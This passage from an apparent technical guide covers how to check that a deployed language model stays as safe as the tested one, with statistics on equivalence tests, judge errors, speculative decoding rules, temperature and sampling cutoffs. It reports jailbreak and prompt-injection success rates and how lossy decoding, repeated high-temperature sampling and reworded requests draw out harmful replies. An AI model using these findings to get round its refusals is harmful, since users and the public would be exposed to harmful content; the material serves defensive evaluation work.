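An evaluator who notices a shift while exploring the data should test it on new prompts. On 200 prompts in Kaya's development set, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied with jailbreaks 10.0 points more often than the original. On 400 new prompts, the shift was 3.8 points and not significant after correction.

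### Show that the rates are close enough

A non-significant McNemar test does not show that two policies are equally safe, because a small test can easily miss a real change. Suppose the true harm rate rises by 5 points, with churn of 10%. With 100 prompts, the exact test at the 5% threshold would detect the rise only about a quarter of the time, and with fewer prompts it would detect it even less often.

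*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) found no significant difference under relaxed verification for any of three pairs of draft and target models. Kadadekar puts the smallest shift the study could reliably detect at 7.4–8.3 points, so the non-significant tests alone are weak evidence. The labels are much better evidence, since only two to four of them changed among 953 prompts. Kadadekar also ran an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points.

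An equivalence test requires the evaluator to choose a margin before seeing the results. The margin is the largest shift that the deployer would accept. The usual method, called two one-sided tests or TOST, tests whether the data rule out a rise as large as the margin, and then whether they rule out a fall as large as the margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can call the policies equivalent within that margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely inside the margin. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.)

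McNemar's test can detect a difference in the same data where an equivalence test shows that the difference is smaller than a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, compared each model's accuracy in the two languages. McNemar's test detected a difference for four models, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and each of the four models had equivalent accuracy in both languages within the chosen margin of 10 points.

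Both tests can also fail, which leaves the question open. Under the judge's labels, Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B was equivalent to the original within 5 points, with a 90% interval from −3.0 to +3.0. When he used human labels for a sample of the same replies, the estimated shift was +0.7 points, but the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, which is too wide to show either a difference or equivalence.

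Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, taken from papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None came with a numerical margin set in advance or with the individual results for the tasks behind the claim. Readers therefore cannot check these claims, though they may still be true.

### How many prompts an equivalence test needs

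The number of prompts depends on the churn and the margin. With n prompts and a true shift of zero, the standard error of the measured shift is about √(churn / n). The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the measured shift. To pass, that shift must be close enough to zero for the whole interval to fit inside the margin m. It falls within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. To give the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true shift is zero, the margin must therefore cover 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors:

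n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × churn / m²

With a margin of 3 points, this gives about 950 prompts at 10% churn and about 1,900 at 20% churn. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts.

| Churn | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 170 | 480 | 4,280 |
| 10% | 340 | 950 | 8,560 |
| 20% | 690 | 1,900 | 17,100 |

Singh's published formula uses 0.84 in place of 1.28 and gives 687 prompts for the first example. If the true shift is zero, 687 prompts give only about 60% power, because the measured shift can be either too high or too low to pass. The item counts in Singh's tables need to be about 39% higher to reach the stated 80% power.

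If the deployer only wants to rule out a rise in harm, the evaluator needs just one of the two tests, and 687 prompts are enough for 80% power. The evaluator should still measure over-refusal separately.

The test needs more prompts if the policies truly differ a little. With 10% churn, a 3-point margin and a true rise of 1 point, it needs about 1,550 prompts instead of 950. The number grows without limit as the true shift approaches the margin.

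An evaluator who tests both policies on the same prompts needs far fewer of them. With a separate set for each policy, a 3-point margin at a 30% harm rate would require about 4,000 prompts per policy. In Singh's accuracy data, using the same prompts reduced the number required by a factor of 4.2 overall, and by factors of 2.3 to 14.7 on individual benchmarks.

Many safety benchmarks are too small to support a narrow margin. SORRY-Bench, which Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 prompts in its base version, enough to support a margin of about 4.4 points at 10% churn. Adding rewordings of the same requests helps less than adding the same number of new requests, because a model is likely to treat similar requests in similar ways. Kaya used a version of the benchmark that included rewordings and based his confidence intervals on its 120 distinct questions.

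### When harm is rare

A margin of 3 points is of little use if the tested harm rate is 0.5%, since it would allow the rate to increase sevenfold. For rare harm, an evaluator can start with an upper limit on the deployed policy's own rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful replies in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For samples with no harmful replies, this gives the 1% limit mentioned earlier for 300 samples and a 0.1% limit for 3,000.

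A single harmful reply among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. If all 300 replies answer the same prompt, the limit applies only to the rate of harmful replies to that prompt. To get a limit on the average rate across a source of prompts, the evaluator can draw 300 prompts from it at random and sample one reply to each.

Two policies can both complete an evaluation without a harmful reply and still have different rates of harm. If the tested policy is harmful 0.1% of the time and the deployed policy 0.5%, the deployed policy will still produce no harmful replies in about 22% of 300-reply evaluations, and the evaluator will miss a fivefold increase. At much lower rates, detecting a change only by counting harmful replies soon requires too many replies to be practical.

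### Errors from the judge

The rule of three bounds only the rate of harm that the judge catches. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, while three general-purpose language models caught 64.8%, 17.4% and 5.9%. If the judge that caught 17.4% flagged none of 300 replies, the upper bound on the true harm rate would be about 5.7%, not 1%.

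Judges also flag harmless replies. If a judge catches a share s of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a policy with a true harm rate h receives a judged rate of

s × h + f × (1 − h)

When s and f are the same for both policies, the judged shift equals the true shift multiplied by (s − f). For the best of the three general-purpose judges, s was 0.648, and its reported scores imply that f was about 0.13. That judge would therefore shrink every true shift by almost half. A poor judge makes equivalence easier to claim, because an equivalence test that passes at 3 points with this judge's labels shows only that the true shift is within about 5.8 points.

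If the judge's error rates differ between the policies, it can report different rates of harm even when the true rates are the same. Suppose both policies are harmful 20% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies from each. If it catches 80% of the tested policy's harmful replies but only 60% of the deployed policy's, perhaps because they are worded differently, the deployed policy will look safer, with a judged rate of 16% compared with 20% for the tested policy.

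*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used a language model as a judge to label hate speech written by other models. The judge's labels differed from human labels on 12.4% of 900 newly generated texts, and its performance varied considerably depending on which model had written the text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) concludes that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that works for one model may not work as well for the other.

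*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct a judged harm rate. The evaluator estimates s and f from a sample of replies labeled by people, then calculates the corrected rate as (judged rate − f) / (s − f). To compare policies, the evaluator should estimate s and f separately for each one and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected rate unless the evaluator accounts for them too.

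Kaya's study shows that the choice of labels can change the result substantially. He labeled every pair in which the judge had called only one reply harmful, plus 25 random pairs in which it had called both harmful and 25 in which it had called both harmless. He did this without seeing which model wrote which reply, then weighted the labels to represent all 562 prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of harmful replies was 21.1% by the judge's labels and 38.3% by Kaya's. The shift was 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 by Kaya's.

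Both sets of labels show an increase in harm, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The 95% interval for the human estimate runs from 6.0 to 33.4 points. It is wide partly because the 25 pairs that the judge had called harmless represent 393 prompts, so changing one label in that group moves an estimated harm rate by 2.8 points. Kaya was also the only person who labeled the replies.

### Replies cut off before the end

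Evaluators often limit reply length to save time, which can affect the labels. Kaya stopped replies at 128 tokens, and 85% of those from the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B reached that limit. Many began with what looked like a refusal, then started to comply, and were cut off at about that point. The judge tended to require that the harmful content appear, whereas Kaya counted a reply that had clearly begun to provide it. They disagreed on 27.9% of the truncated replies and 12.9% of the complete ones.

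Truncation can create a false shift if one policy takes longer to reach the harmful part of a response. A wordier deployed policy could seem safer only because the evaluator cut off its responses before that part. To check for this, an evaluator can compare how often each policy reaches the length limit and rerun some of the prompts with a higher limit. Kaya tripled the limit for 150 prompts, and the shift for Qwen2.5-3B went from 4.0 to 6.0 points. This suggests that truncation did not cause the shift, although 150 prompts are too few to measure the effect of truncation precisely.

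## Check speculative decoding

Speculative decoding saves time because the large target model checks several of the draft model's proposed tokens in one pass, instead of running once for every token. The server goes through the proposals from left to right, replaces the first one it rejects, and discards every proposal after it. If it accepts every proposal, it draws one extra token from the target.

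The draft model in speculative decoding can be far less safe than the target model, so whether a safety result carries over depends on the rule for accepting the draft model's proposals. On 200 jailbreak prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 10.5% for Qwen3-8B, the target, and 80.5% for Qwen3-0.6B, its draft model.

### Why the lossless rule preserves the policy

Let p(x) be the target's probability for token x after the text so far, and q(x) the draft's probability for the same token. The lossless rule has two parts:

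1. Accept a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x) / q(x)).
2. After a rejection, draw a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

The server can output x in two ways. In the first, the draft proposes x and the server accepts it, which has probability q(x) × min(1, p(x) / q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). In the second, the server rejects a proposal and draws x as the replacement. The total probability of a rejection is

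D = 1 − Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = Σ max(0, p(x) − q(x))

D is also the constant that makes the replacement probabilities add up to one. The second way therefore has probability D × max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / D, and D cancels. Adding the two ways gives

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

This holds at every position, whatever the preceding text, so every complete reply has the same probability as it would from the target model alone. D is the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions. A poor draft model makes D larger, which causes more rejections and slows the server, but it does not change the probability of any reply.

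Suppose that after a harmful request the target's next token begins a refusal with probability 0.7, a hedge with probability 0.2 and compliance with probability 0.1. The draft's probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The server accepts every proposed refusal and hedge, but only a fifth of proposed compliance (0.1 / 0.5). Accepted proposals therefore contribute 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the output probabilities. The server rejects the remaining proposals, which have a total probability of 0.4, and replaces them all with refusals, because refusal is the only option with a lower probability in the draft than in the target. The output probabilities are then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, exactly the same as the target's.

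In this proof, p is the target's distribution after the server applies the temperature and any top-k or top-p cutoff. So a lossless server running at T = 1 reproduces the target at T = 1, which may not be the policy the evaluator tested.

### What lossy rules do to the same example

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the output distributions of four families of lossy rules.

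With lenience, the server accepts a token with probability min(1, p(x) / (ℓ × q(x))), where ℓ is a number between 0 and 1. At ℓ = 0.5, it accepts two fifths of proposed compliance instead of one fifth, so compliance doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. No token's probability can exceed p(x) / ℓ, but this cap applies to each token separately, so at ℓ = 0.5 a particular three-token opening could become up to eight times as likely.

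Interpolation outputs a weighted average of the two distributions, λp + (1 − λ)q.

Judge-based rules use a trained classifier to decide whether to keep a token that the draft model gives a higher probability than the target model does. In the example, compliance stays at 0.1 if the classifier rejects such tokens and rises to 0.5 if it accepts them. The paper trained its classifier on mathematics and coding problems, which would have taught it little about when a refusal matters.

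Truncation-based rules accept any proposal from an allowed set, which the server builds from the target's probabilities. One version allows every token with at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 0.07, so the server allows all three options and outputs the draft's distribution. With a fraction of 0.2, the threshold is 0.14, so the server no longer allows compliance. Raising the fraction from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore lowers the probability of compliance from 0.5 to 0, although the target's probability is 0.1 in both cases.

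| Rule | Refuse | Hedge | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lenience, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Judge-based, compliance accepted | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Truncation-based, all three allowed | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Truncation-based, compliance excluded | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The paper's experiments measured task performance and did not cover refusals, but two results matter for choosing a rule. A truncation-based rule scored only 0.38 points below the target with the same cutoff on easy mathematics problems but 6.67 points below it on competition problems, so an easy benchmark can hide most of the distortion. In a coding experiment, a rule that capped overrated tokens, as lenience does, solved 75–76% of problems at every setting, while a rule without the cap solved 50–66%. This result favors a rule with a cap if a deployer has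 to use a lossy one.

### A real server with a lossless rule

Kadadekar tested whether a server running vLLM behaves as the proof predicts at temperature zero, where a lossless rule keeps a proposal only if it is the target's top choice. The core experiment used three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models and produced 16,783 replies. Kadadekar calls them all paired samples, but 4,765 came from models running alone. The direct test of the lossless rule is a set of 2,859 comparisons between a reply with speculative decoding and the target's own reply to the same prompt.

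The two texts were identical in 90.66% of comparisons. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the rest to rounding, and only ten of them changed a safety label. Even if all ten labels had changed in the same direction, the net shift would have been 0.35 percentage points.

Kadadekar also trained a draft model to prefer harmful replies. On its own, this model refused 2% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary draft. The same target produced identical text with either draft in all 4,006 replies, though these came from 953 prompts run under several settings, so they are not 4,006 independent tests. The proof predicts this result, so the experiment mainly checks for software errors. Anyone who repeats it should also record how often the server accepts each draft's proposals, because a server that ignored the new draft would produce identical text too.

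The significance tests could easily miss shifts smaller than 7.4–8.3 points. The study covers only one version of vLLM, two model families and temperature zero. It does not cover multi-turn conversations, agents, or methods such as EAGLE and Medusa, in which the draft proposes a branching tree of continuations. Kadadekar ran one 70-billion-parameter target only with speculative decoding, so that run has no baseline.

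The study's result for relaxed verification is weak evidence about lossy rules, because those runs were most likely a second test of lossless verification. Kadadekar selected "typical acceptance", which is normally a lossy rule, through a vLLM setting called "probabilistic". But vLLM's source code describes its sampler as strictly following the original lossless algorithm.

### How much lossy rules raise attack success

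Zhang and colleagues tested six lossy methods at temperature zero on two pairs of models. Qwen3-0.6B drafted for Qwen3-8B in one pair, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama drafted for an 8-billion-parameter Llama in the other. The researchers tested security with 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 prompt injections, and utility with 164 coding problems and 200 mathematics problems. They ran each method at settings from cautious to permissive and averaged the results.

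They report retention, which measures where a system's score falls between the draft's and the target's:

retention = (score − draft score) / (target score − draft score)

A retention of 1 means matching the target model, and 0 means matching the draft model. For the Qwen pair, lossy methods averaged a retention of 0.744 on the security tests and 0.905 on the utility tests.

Retention can make a large rise in harm look small, so it helps to convert it back to an attack success rate. On the jailbreak prompts, the Qwen target resisted 89.5% of attacks and the draft resisted 19.5%. Average retention was 0.782, which corresponds to resisting 0.195 + 0.782 × (0.895 − 0.195), or 74.2%, of attacks. Attack success therefore rose from 10.5% to about 26%. The table applies the same conversion to every test.

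| Test | Qwen target | Qwen lossy | Llama target | Llama lossy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success | 10.5% | 25.8% | 8.5% | 34.3% |
| Prompt injection success | 18.0% | 41.7% | 17.0% | 35.9% |
| Coding problems solved | 85.4% | 79.6% | 70.1% | 65.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 93.0% | 90.1% | 82.0% | 78.5% |

The methods differ widely in speed and jailbreak success. MARS accepts the target's second choice only when its score is close to that of the first. With the Qwen pair, it left jailbreak success at about 11%, but generation on those prompts was only 1.13 times as fast as with the target alone. SpecCascade was 1.60 times as fast, with jailbreak success of about 41%. A method can also do well with one pair and badly with another. FSD accepts a proposal whenever the two models' distributions are close enough, and its jailbreak success rate was about 16% with the Qwen pair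 and 40% with the Llama pair.

For several methods, security retention began to fall when the server accepted about 30% of proposals, while utility stayed near its baseline until about 70%. An engineer who loosened the acceptance rule until scores on ordinary benchmarks, such as coding, dropped would already have lost some of the target model's refusals. The position-weighted limit described earlier helps explain the difference, since a few early tokens can determine whether a reply is harmful.

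For these models, lossy rules also added little speed on coding and mathematics, where most users would want it. Averaged over methods and settings, they were at most 7% faster than lossless verification. On the jailbreak prompts, the Qwen pair's speedup rose from 1.05 with the lossless rule to 1.54 with lossy ones, probably because the draft and target differ on whether to refuse, so a lossless server rejects many proposals. Lossy rules save time by skipping some of those rejections, including ones that would have preserved a refusal.

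### A lossless run that fell short of its target

One result in the same study appears to contradict the proof. With the Llama pair, lossless verification retained only 0.909 of the target's performance on the jailbreak prompts, which means attack success rose from 8.5% (17 of 200 attacks) to about 15.9% (about 32 of 200). The Qwen pair had a similar gap on prompt injections, where attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the target.

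At temperature zero, a lossless rule should reproduce the target model's text exactly. Random sampling cannot explain the gap, and neither can the choice of prompts if both runs used the same 200. The most plausible causes are rounding differences that changed the labels of borderline replies, inconsistent labeling by the judge (GPT-4o-mini), and a fault in the implementation. To explain the gap alone, rounding would have to change far more labels here than in Kadadekar's study, where fewer than one label changed per 200 replies. Jailbreak prompts may produce more borderline replies than that study's mix of tests did.

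A deployer who finds a gap like this can compare the two sets of replies. If the texts match but the labels differ, the judge is the cause. If the texts differ, the deployer can find the first token where they diverge and check whether the target model's top two scores there were nearly tied. A near tie suggests rounding, and a wide margin suggests a fault.

The main finding still holds with lossless runs as the baseline. Average jailbreak success under lossy rules is about 17 points higher for the Qwen pair and 18 points higher for the Llama pair. But if a lossless run can differ from its target model by seven points, gaps of a few points between lossy methods are too small to rank them.

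### Stricter checks on the first tokens

Zhang and colleagues propose SecureSD, a remedy that applies the lossless rule to the first L tokens of a reply and the lossy rule to the rest. The table shows attack success, converted from average retention across the six methods.

| Test | Lossy | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 8 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, jailbreak | 25.8% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
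| Llama, jailbreak | 34.3% | 30.9% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 8.5% |
| Qwen, prompt injection | 41.7% | 32.7% | 24.9% | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama, prompt injection | 35.9% | 28.2% | 25.1% | 25.5% | 17.0% |

One strict token was enough for the Qwen pair on jailbreaks, but the Llama pair needed four. The Llama pair's lossy output stayed far from the target's distribution for several tokens, whereas the Qwen pair's deviation shrank quickly. The remedy worked less well on prompt injections, where attack success remained six to nine points above the target's even with eight strict tokens.

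The Llama pair also did better on jailbreaks with four strict tokens (8.3%) than with the lossless rule throughout (15.9%). Applying the strict check to only some tokens should not be safer than applying it to all of them, which is another reason to suspect measurement error in the lossless run.

For these two pairs, four strict tokens left the average speedup on the jailbreak prompts almost unchanged, and eight reduced it by about 3%. Results were less consistent with larger targets. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen target, one strict token reduced the speedup on jailbreak prompts from 1.99 to 1.75. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama target, one strict token raised retention on those prompts only from 0.571 to 0.690, so a deployer of that pair would probably need a longer strict window.

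The remedy also helped against the prompt injections mentioned earlier, which here delayed the harmful part of the reply past a strict window of 12 tokens. Attack success fell close to the target's level, from 58.5% to 39.5% for the Qwen pair (target 37.5%) and from 64.0% to 45.0% for the Llama pair (target 42.0%). They explain that once the opening follows the target, the draft's later proposals fit the target's predictions less well, so the server rejects more of them.

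Models that write out their reasoning before answering need separate tests. If the server starts the strict window at the beginning of the output, the window covers only the first part of the reasoning and ends long before the visible answer begins.

SecureSD is a reasonable choice for a deployer committed to a lossy rule. For models like the two main pairs, though, lossless verification is simpler. It gives most of the speed on ordinary tasks and doesn't create a new policy to evaluate.

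### Find out which rule a server uses

The first thing to check is the server's configuration. According to vLLM's guide *Speculative Decoding*, the key `rejection_sample_method` can be "strict" (the default), "probabilistic" or "synthetic". The guide describes vLLM's verification as lossless up to the limits of numerical precision.

The "synthetic" setting is an exception, because it accepts proposals at a preset rate regardless of the target's probabilities. It can simulate the speed of a better draft, but its output is not a sample from the target, so no safety result for the target applies to it. AMD's *Forced acceptance length* documents a similar option in another engine. vLLM Ascend's *Speculative Decoding Guide* covers a related server in which the same key can turn on block verification, which checks several tokens together and can also be lossless.

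Other software has offered lossy rules as ordinary options. One version of Modular's serving software lists "typical-acceptance" among its strategies. Modular's *SpeculativeConfig* also has an option, off by default, to relax acceptance for thinking tokens only. Turning it on changes the policy even if the server checks the final answer losslessly, because the answer depends on the reasoning before it.

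A setting may not run the rule its name suggests. In vLLM, the "probabilistic" setting ran a fallback rule because the code did not pass the draft model's probabilities to the sampler. The developer bedeks (2026) submitted a fix in April 2026, titled *Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection*.

A fallback of this kind can still be lossless. Suppose the server accepts a proposed token x with probability p(x) and otherwise draws from p with x removed. Any other token y then appears with probability (1 − p(x)) × p(y) / (1 − p(x)) = p(y), so the output follows the target distribution. Decoding is slower, though, because the server would accept 30% of proposals in the earlier example instead of 60%.

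Operators can also add rules that the official documentation doesn't list, and a method's description may not make clear that the method is lossy. *VIA-SD* (Xian, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a slimmed-down version of the target checks some of the draft's tokens and can write replacements itself. The paper presents this mainly as a gain in efficiency, with experiments on summarization, translation, reasoning, question answering and coding. A useful question for a vendor is whether the output provably follows the full target's distribution.

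An engineer with access to both models can test the rule directly:

- Compare the acceptance rate with the models' overlap, which is the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens. With the standard lossless rule, the server accepts each proposal with exactly this probability. In the earlier example that is 60%, compared with 70% under lenience and 100% under the truncation-based rule that allows all three options. For greedy decoding, the overlap is the share of positions at which both models have the same top token. A rate clearly above the overlap means that the rule is lossy.
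- Swap the draft at temperature zero, as Kadadekar did. With a lossless rule, the text should stay the same apart from rounding effects. The prompts should include ones on which the draft and target behave differently, because even a lossy rule changes little where they agree.
- Above temperature zero, sample the first token many times with and without speculative decoding. About 200 samples of each would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 10% to 20%.

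Customers of a hosted service usually cannot run the first two tests, so they need to ask the provider for the acceptance rule, its threshold and the exact draft model. Under a lossy rule, the draft model is part of the policy, so updating it calls for a new safety test even if nothing else changes.

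## Check the sampling temperature

A lossless server reproduces the target model's policy at whatever temperature it uses, so the deployer still has to check the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely replies more common, including harmful replies from a model that usually refuses. Over the usual range of settings, the average harm rate often changes little, but the chance that a user gets a harmful reply by asking repeatedly can change a great deal.

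### How temperature changes a rare reply

Suppose that after a harmful request the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies, and that at T = 1 it complies 1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the token scores by T raises the odds of compliance to the power 1/T, so they become about 1 to 709 at T = 0.7 and about 1 to 34 at T = 1.3.

| | T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 |
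|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance in one reply | 0% | 0.14% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Compliance at least once in 100 replies | 0% | 13% | 63% | 94% |

A greedy test would miss this risk, as in the earlier "Sorry" and "Sure" example. A user who made 100 attempts at T = 1 would probably succeed at least once.

Temperature has the opposite effect when compliance is the more likely option. A model that complies 99% of the time at T = 1 complies every time under greedy decoding and 97.2% of the time at T = 1.3.

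The two effects can cancel in an average. If a model complies 30% of the time at T = 1 on half of a benchmark's prompts and 70% of the time on the other half, its mean compliance rate is 50% at every temperature. But under greedy decoding only half the prompts ever get a compliant reply, while at T = 1 nearly 99% get at least one in ten tries.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 100 malicious prompts. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied.

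### Cutoffs on unlikely tokens

The cutoffs a server applies before sampling can matter as much as the temperature. In the 1% example, a top-p of 0.95 removes compliance at T = 1, because refusal alone exceeds 95%. Compliance returns at a temperature of about 1.56, where its probability jumps from zero to 5%. A top-k of 20 keeps both options at every temperature. Min-p sampling keeps each token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, it excludes compliance until the temperature reaches about 2.

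This difference between the cutoffs also appears in real models. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) found Llama 3.1 8B considerably easier to jailbreak under top-k than under top-p sampling. It attributes this to top-k always keeping k tokens, however unlikely some of them are. But a cutoff can also remove a rare refusal. If the model complies 96% of the time, a top-p of 0.95 makes compliance certain.

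At high temperatures, the main problem is often that the text falls apart. Suppose one token has a probability of 99.9% and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1% equally. At T = 2, those others together have a probability of 91%. A top-p of 0.9 hardly helps, since it keeps about 89,000 of them. A top-k of 20 reduces their share to 0.2%, and a min-p of 0.1 removes them all. (These figures assume that the server applies the temperature first. If it applied top-p first, only the top token would remain, so the order of the steps is part of the policy.)

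In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), a detector flagged 70.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies as degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. The model's shipped settings use a top-p of 0.9 and no other cutoff.

### How often single prompts flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often sampling changes a model's decision on the same request. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using each of the 20 combinations of four temperatures and five random seeds, with no top-p or top-k cutoff. A judge labeled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 configurations.

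The table shows the share of prompts that received more than one label in five runs at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of these flips are between refusal and partial compliance, not between refusal and a harmful answer. When partial compliance is counted as refusal, the average share of prompts that flipped across all 20 configurations drops from 24.9% to 11.4%. Copyright requests were the least stable. For 89.3% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests.

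Some flips also come from the judge or from rounding. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five greedy runs for only 154 prompts (17.6%), and for nine of those the judge still gave mixed labels to the identical responses. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to the noise.

Larsen also estimated how many samples an evaluator needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy reply matched the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time. At T = 1, one reply matched it 90.3% of the time and three replies 94.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the replies being checked were among the five that set the majority. A majority label can also hide the most important risk, since a prompt that gets a harmful reply in two of five runs is still labeled a refusal.

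### When incoherent replies look safe

Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at the highest temperature, T = 1. His label counts imply an average of about 6% across all temperatures. He suggests that the rate may have been lower at T = 1 because the text was less coherent and failed to engage with the request, not because the model was safer.

This explanation is plausible because instructions are usually longer than refusals. If each token has a 0.5% chance of making the text incoherent, a 20-token refusal stays coherent 90% of the time, but a 300-token set of instructions does so only 22% of the time. A higher temperature could therefore make the model start to comply more often but finish a usable answer less often. Larsen's judge had no label for incoherent text, so his data can't confirm this.

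A different judge can classify the same garbled text as harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged requests at Ollama's standard temperature. The apparent success rate was 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model evaluated the answers. The study does not establish whether the extra successes from repeated sampling are real or partly incoherent replies that passed the evaluator. An evaluator can avoid both errors by labeling incoherent replies separately.

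### Harm that appears only after thousands of samples

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful queries with no jailbreak wording. For each query, they compared one greedy reply with 10,000 samples at T = 1.

| Model | Harmful greedy reply | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
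| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B includes many queries for which the model can produce a harmful reply but very rarely does, so it does not mean that the model usually complies. Rare replies still matter to a service with many users. If a million requests a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the operator should expect about one a day. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. The order of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B reversed after 1,000 samples per query.

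Judge errors could inflate these figures. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful reply to 63% of queries. If the judge's error rate was the same for every reply, the Olmo result limits it to about one in 50,000, which would account for no more than 18 points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%. But the error rate may differ between models.

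The figures are also specific to the policy that Angell and colleagues sampled. A strict top-p cutoff on the server would exclude some of the rare replies they found, and a higher temperature could make those replies more frequent.

### Estimate a rare rate with fewer samples

Few evaluators can afford 10,000 replies per prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. The evaluator samples replies from a less safe version of the model, called the proposal, and then corrects for having used the wrong model:

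harm rate ≈ (1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

The sum runs over k replies from the proposal. For each reply x, h(x) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is its probability under the policy of interest, and q(x) is its probability under the proposal.

Suppose harmful replies have a probability of 0.01% under the deployed policy and 20% under the proposal, and the ratio between the two probabilities is the same for every harmful reply. Each harmful reply sampled from the proposal then counts as 0.0005 of a harmful reply. In 500 samples from the proposal, the evaluator would see about 100 of them, which gives the correct estimate of 0.01%. With 500 samples from the deployed policy, the evaluator would have only a 5% chance of seeing any.

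In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to produce matching estimates. It needs access to the model's weights, and it works well only if the proposal's harmful replies resemble those of the deployed model. If the deployed model has a way of complying that the proposal almost never uses, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

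For a deployment check, an evaluator has to calculate p(x), the deployed policy's probability of giving reply x, with the temperature and cutoffs used in deployment. p(x) is then zero for any reply that top-p excludes. In principle, the evaluator can estimate the harm rate at several temperatures from one set of replies by recalculating p(x) at each temperature. The estimates become less reliable as the deployed policy differs more from the proposal, the distribution from which the replies were sampled.

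Even a precise estimate applies only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 queries. For one query, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

### Forecast from a small test to a large deployment

A deployed system also receives far more prompts than any evaluation contains, and some will be riskier than any the evaluator tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how risky the worst ones will be. It starts from each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply shows the unwanted behavior.

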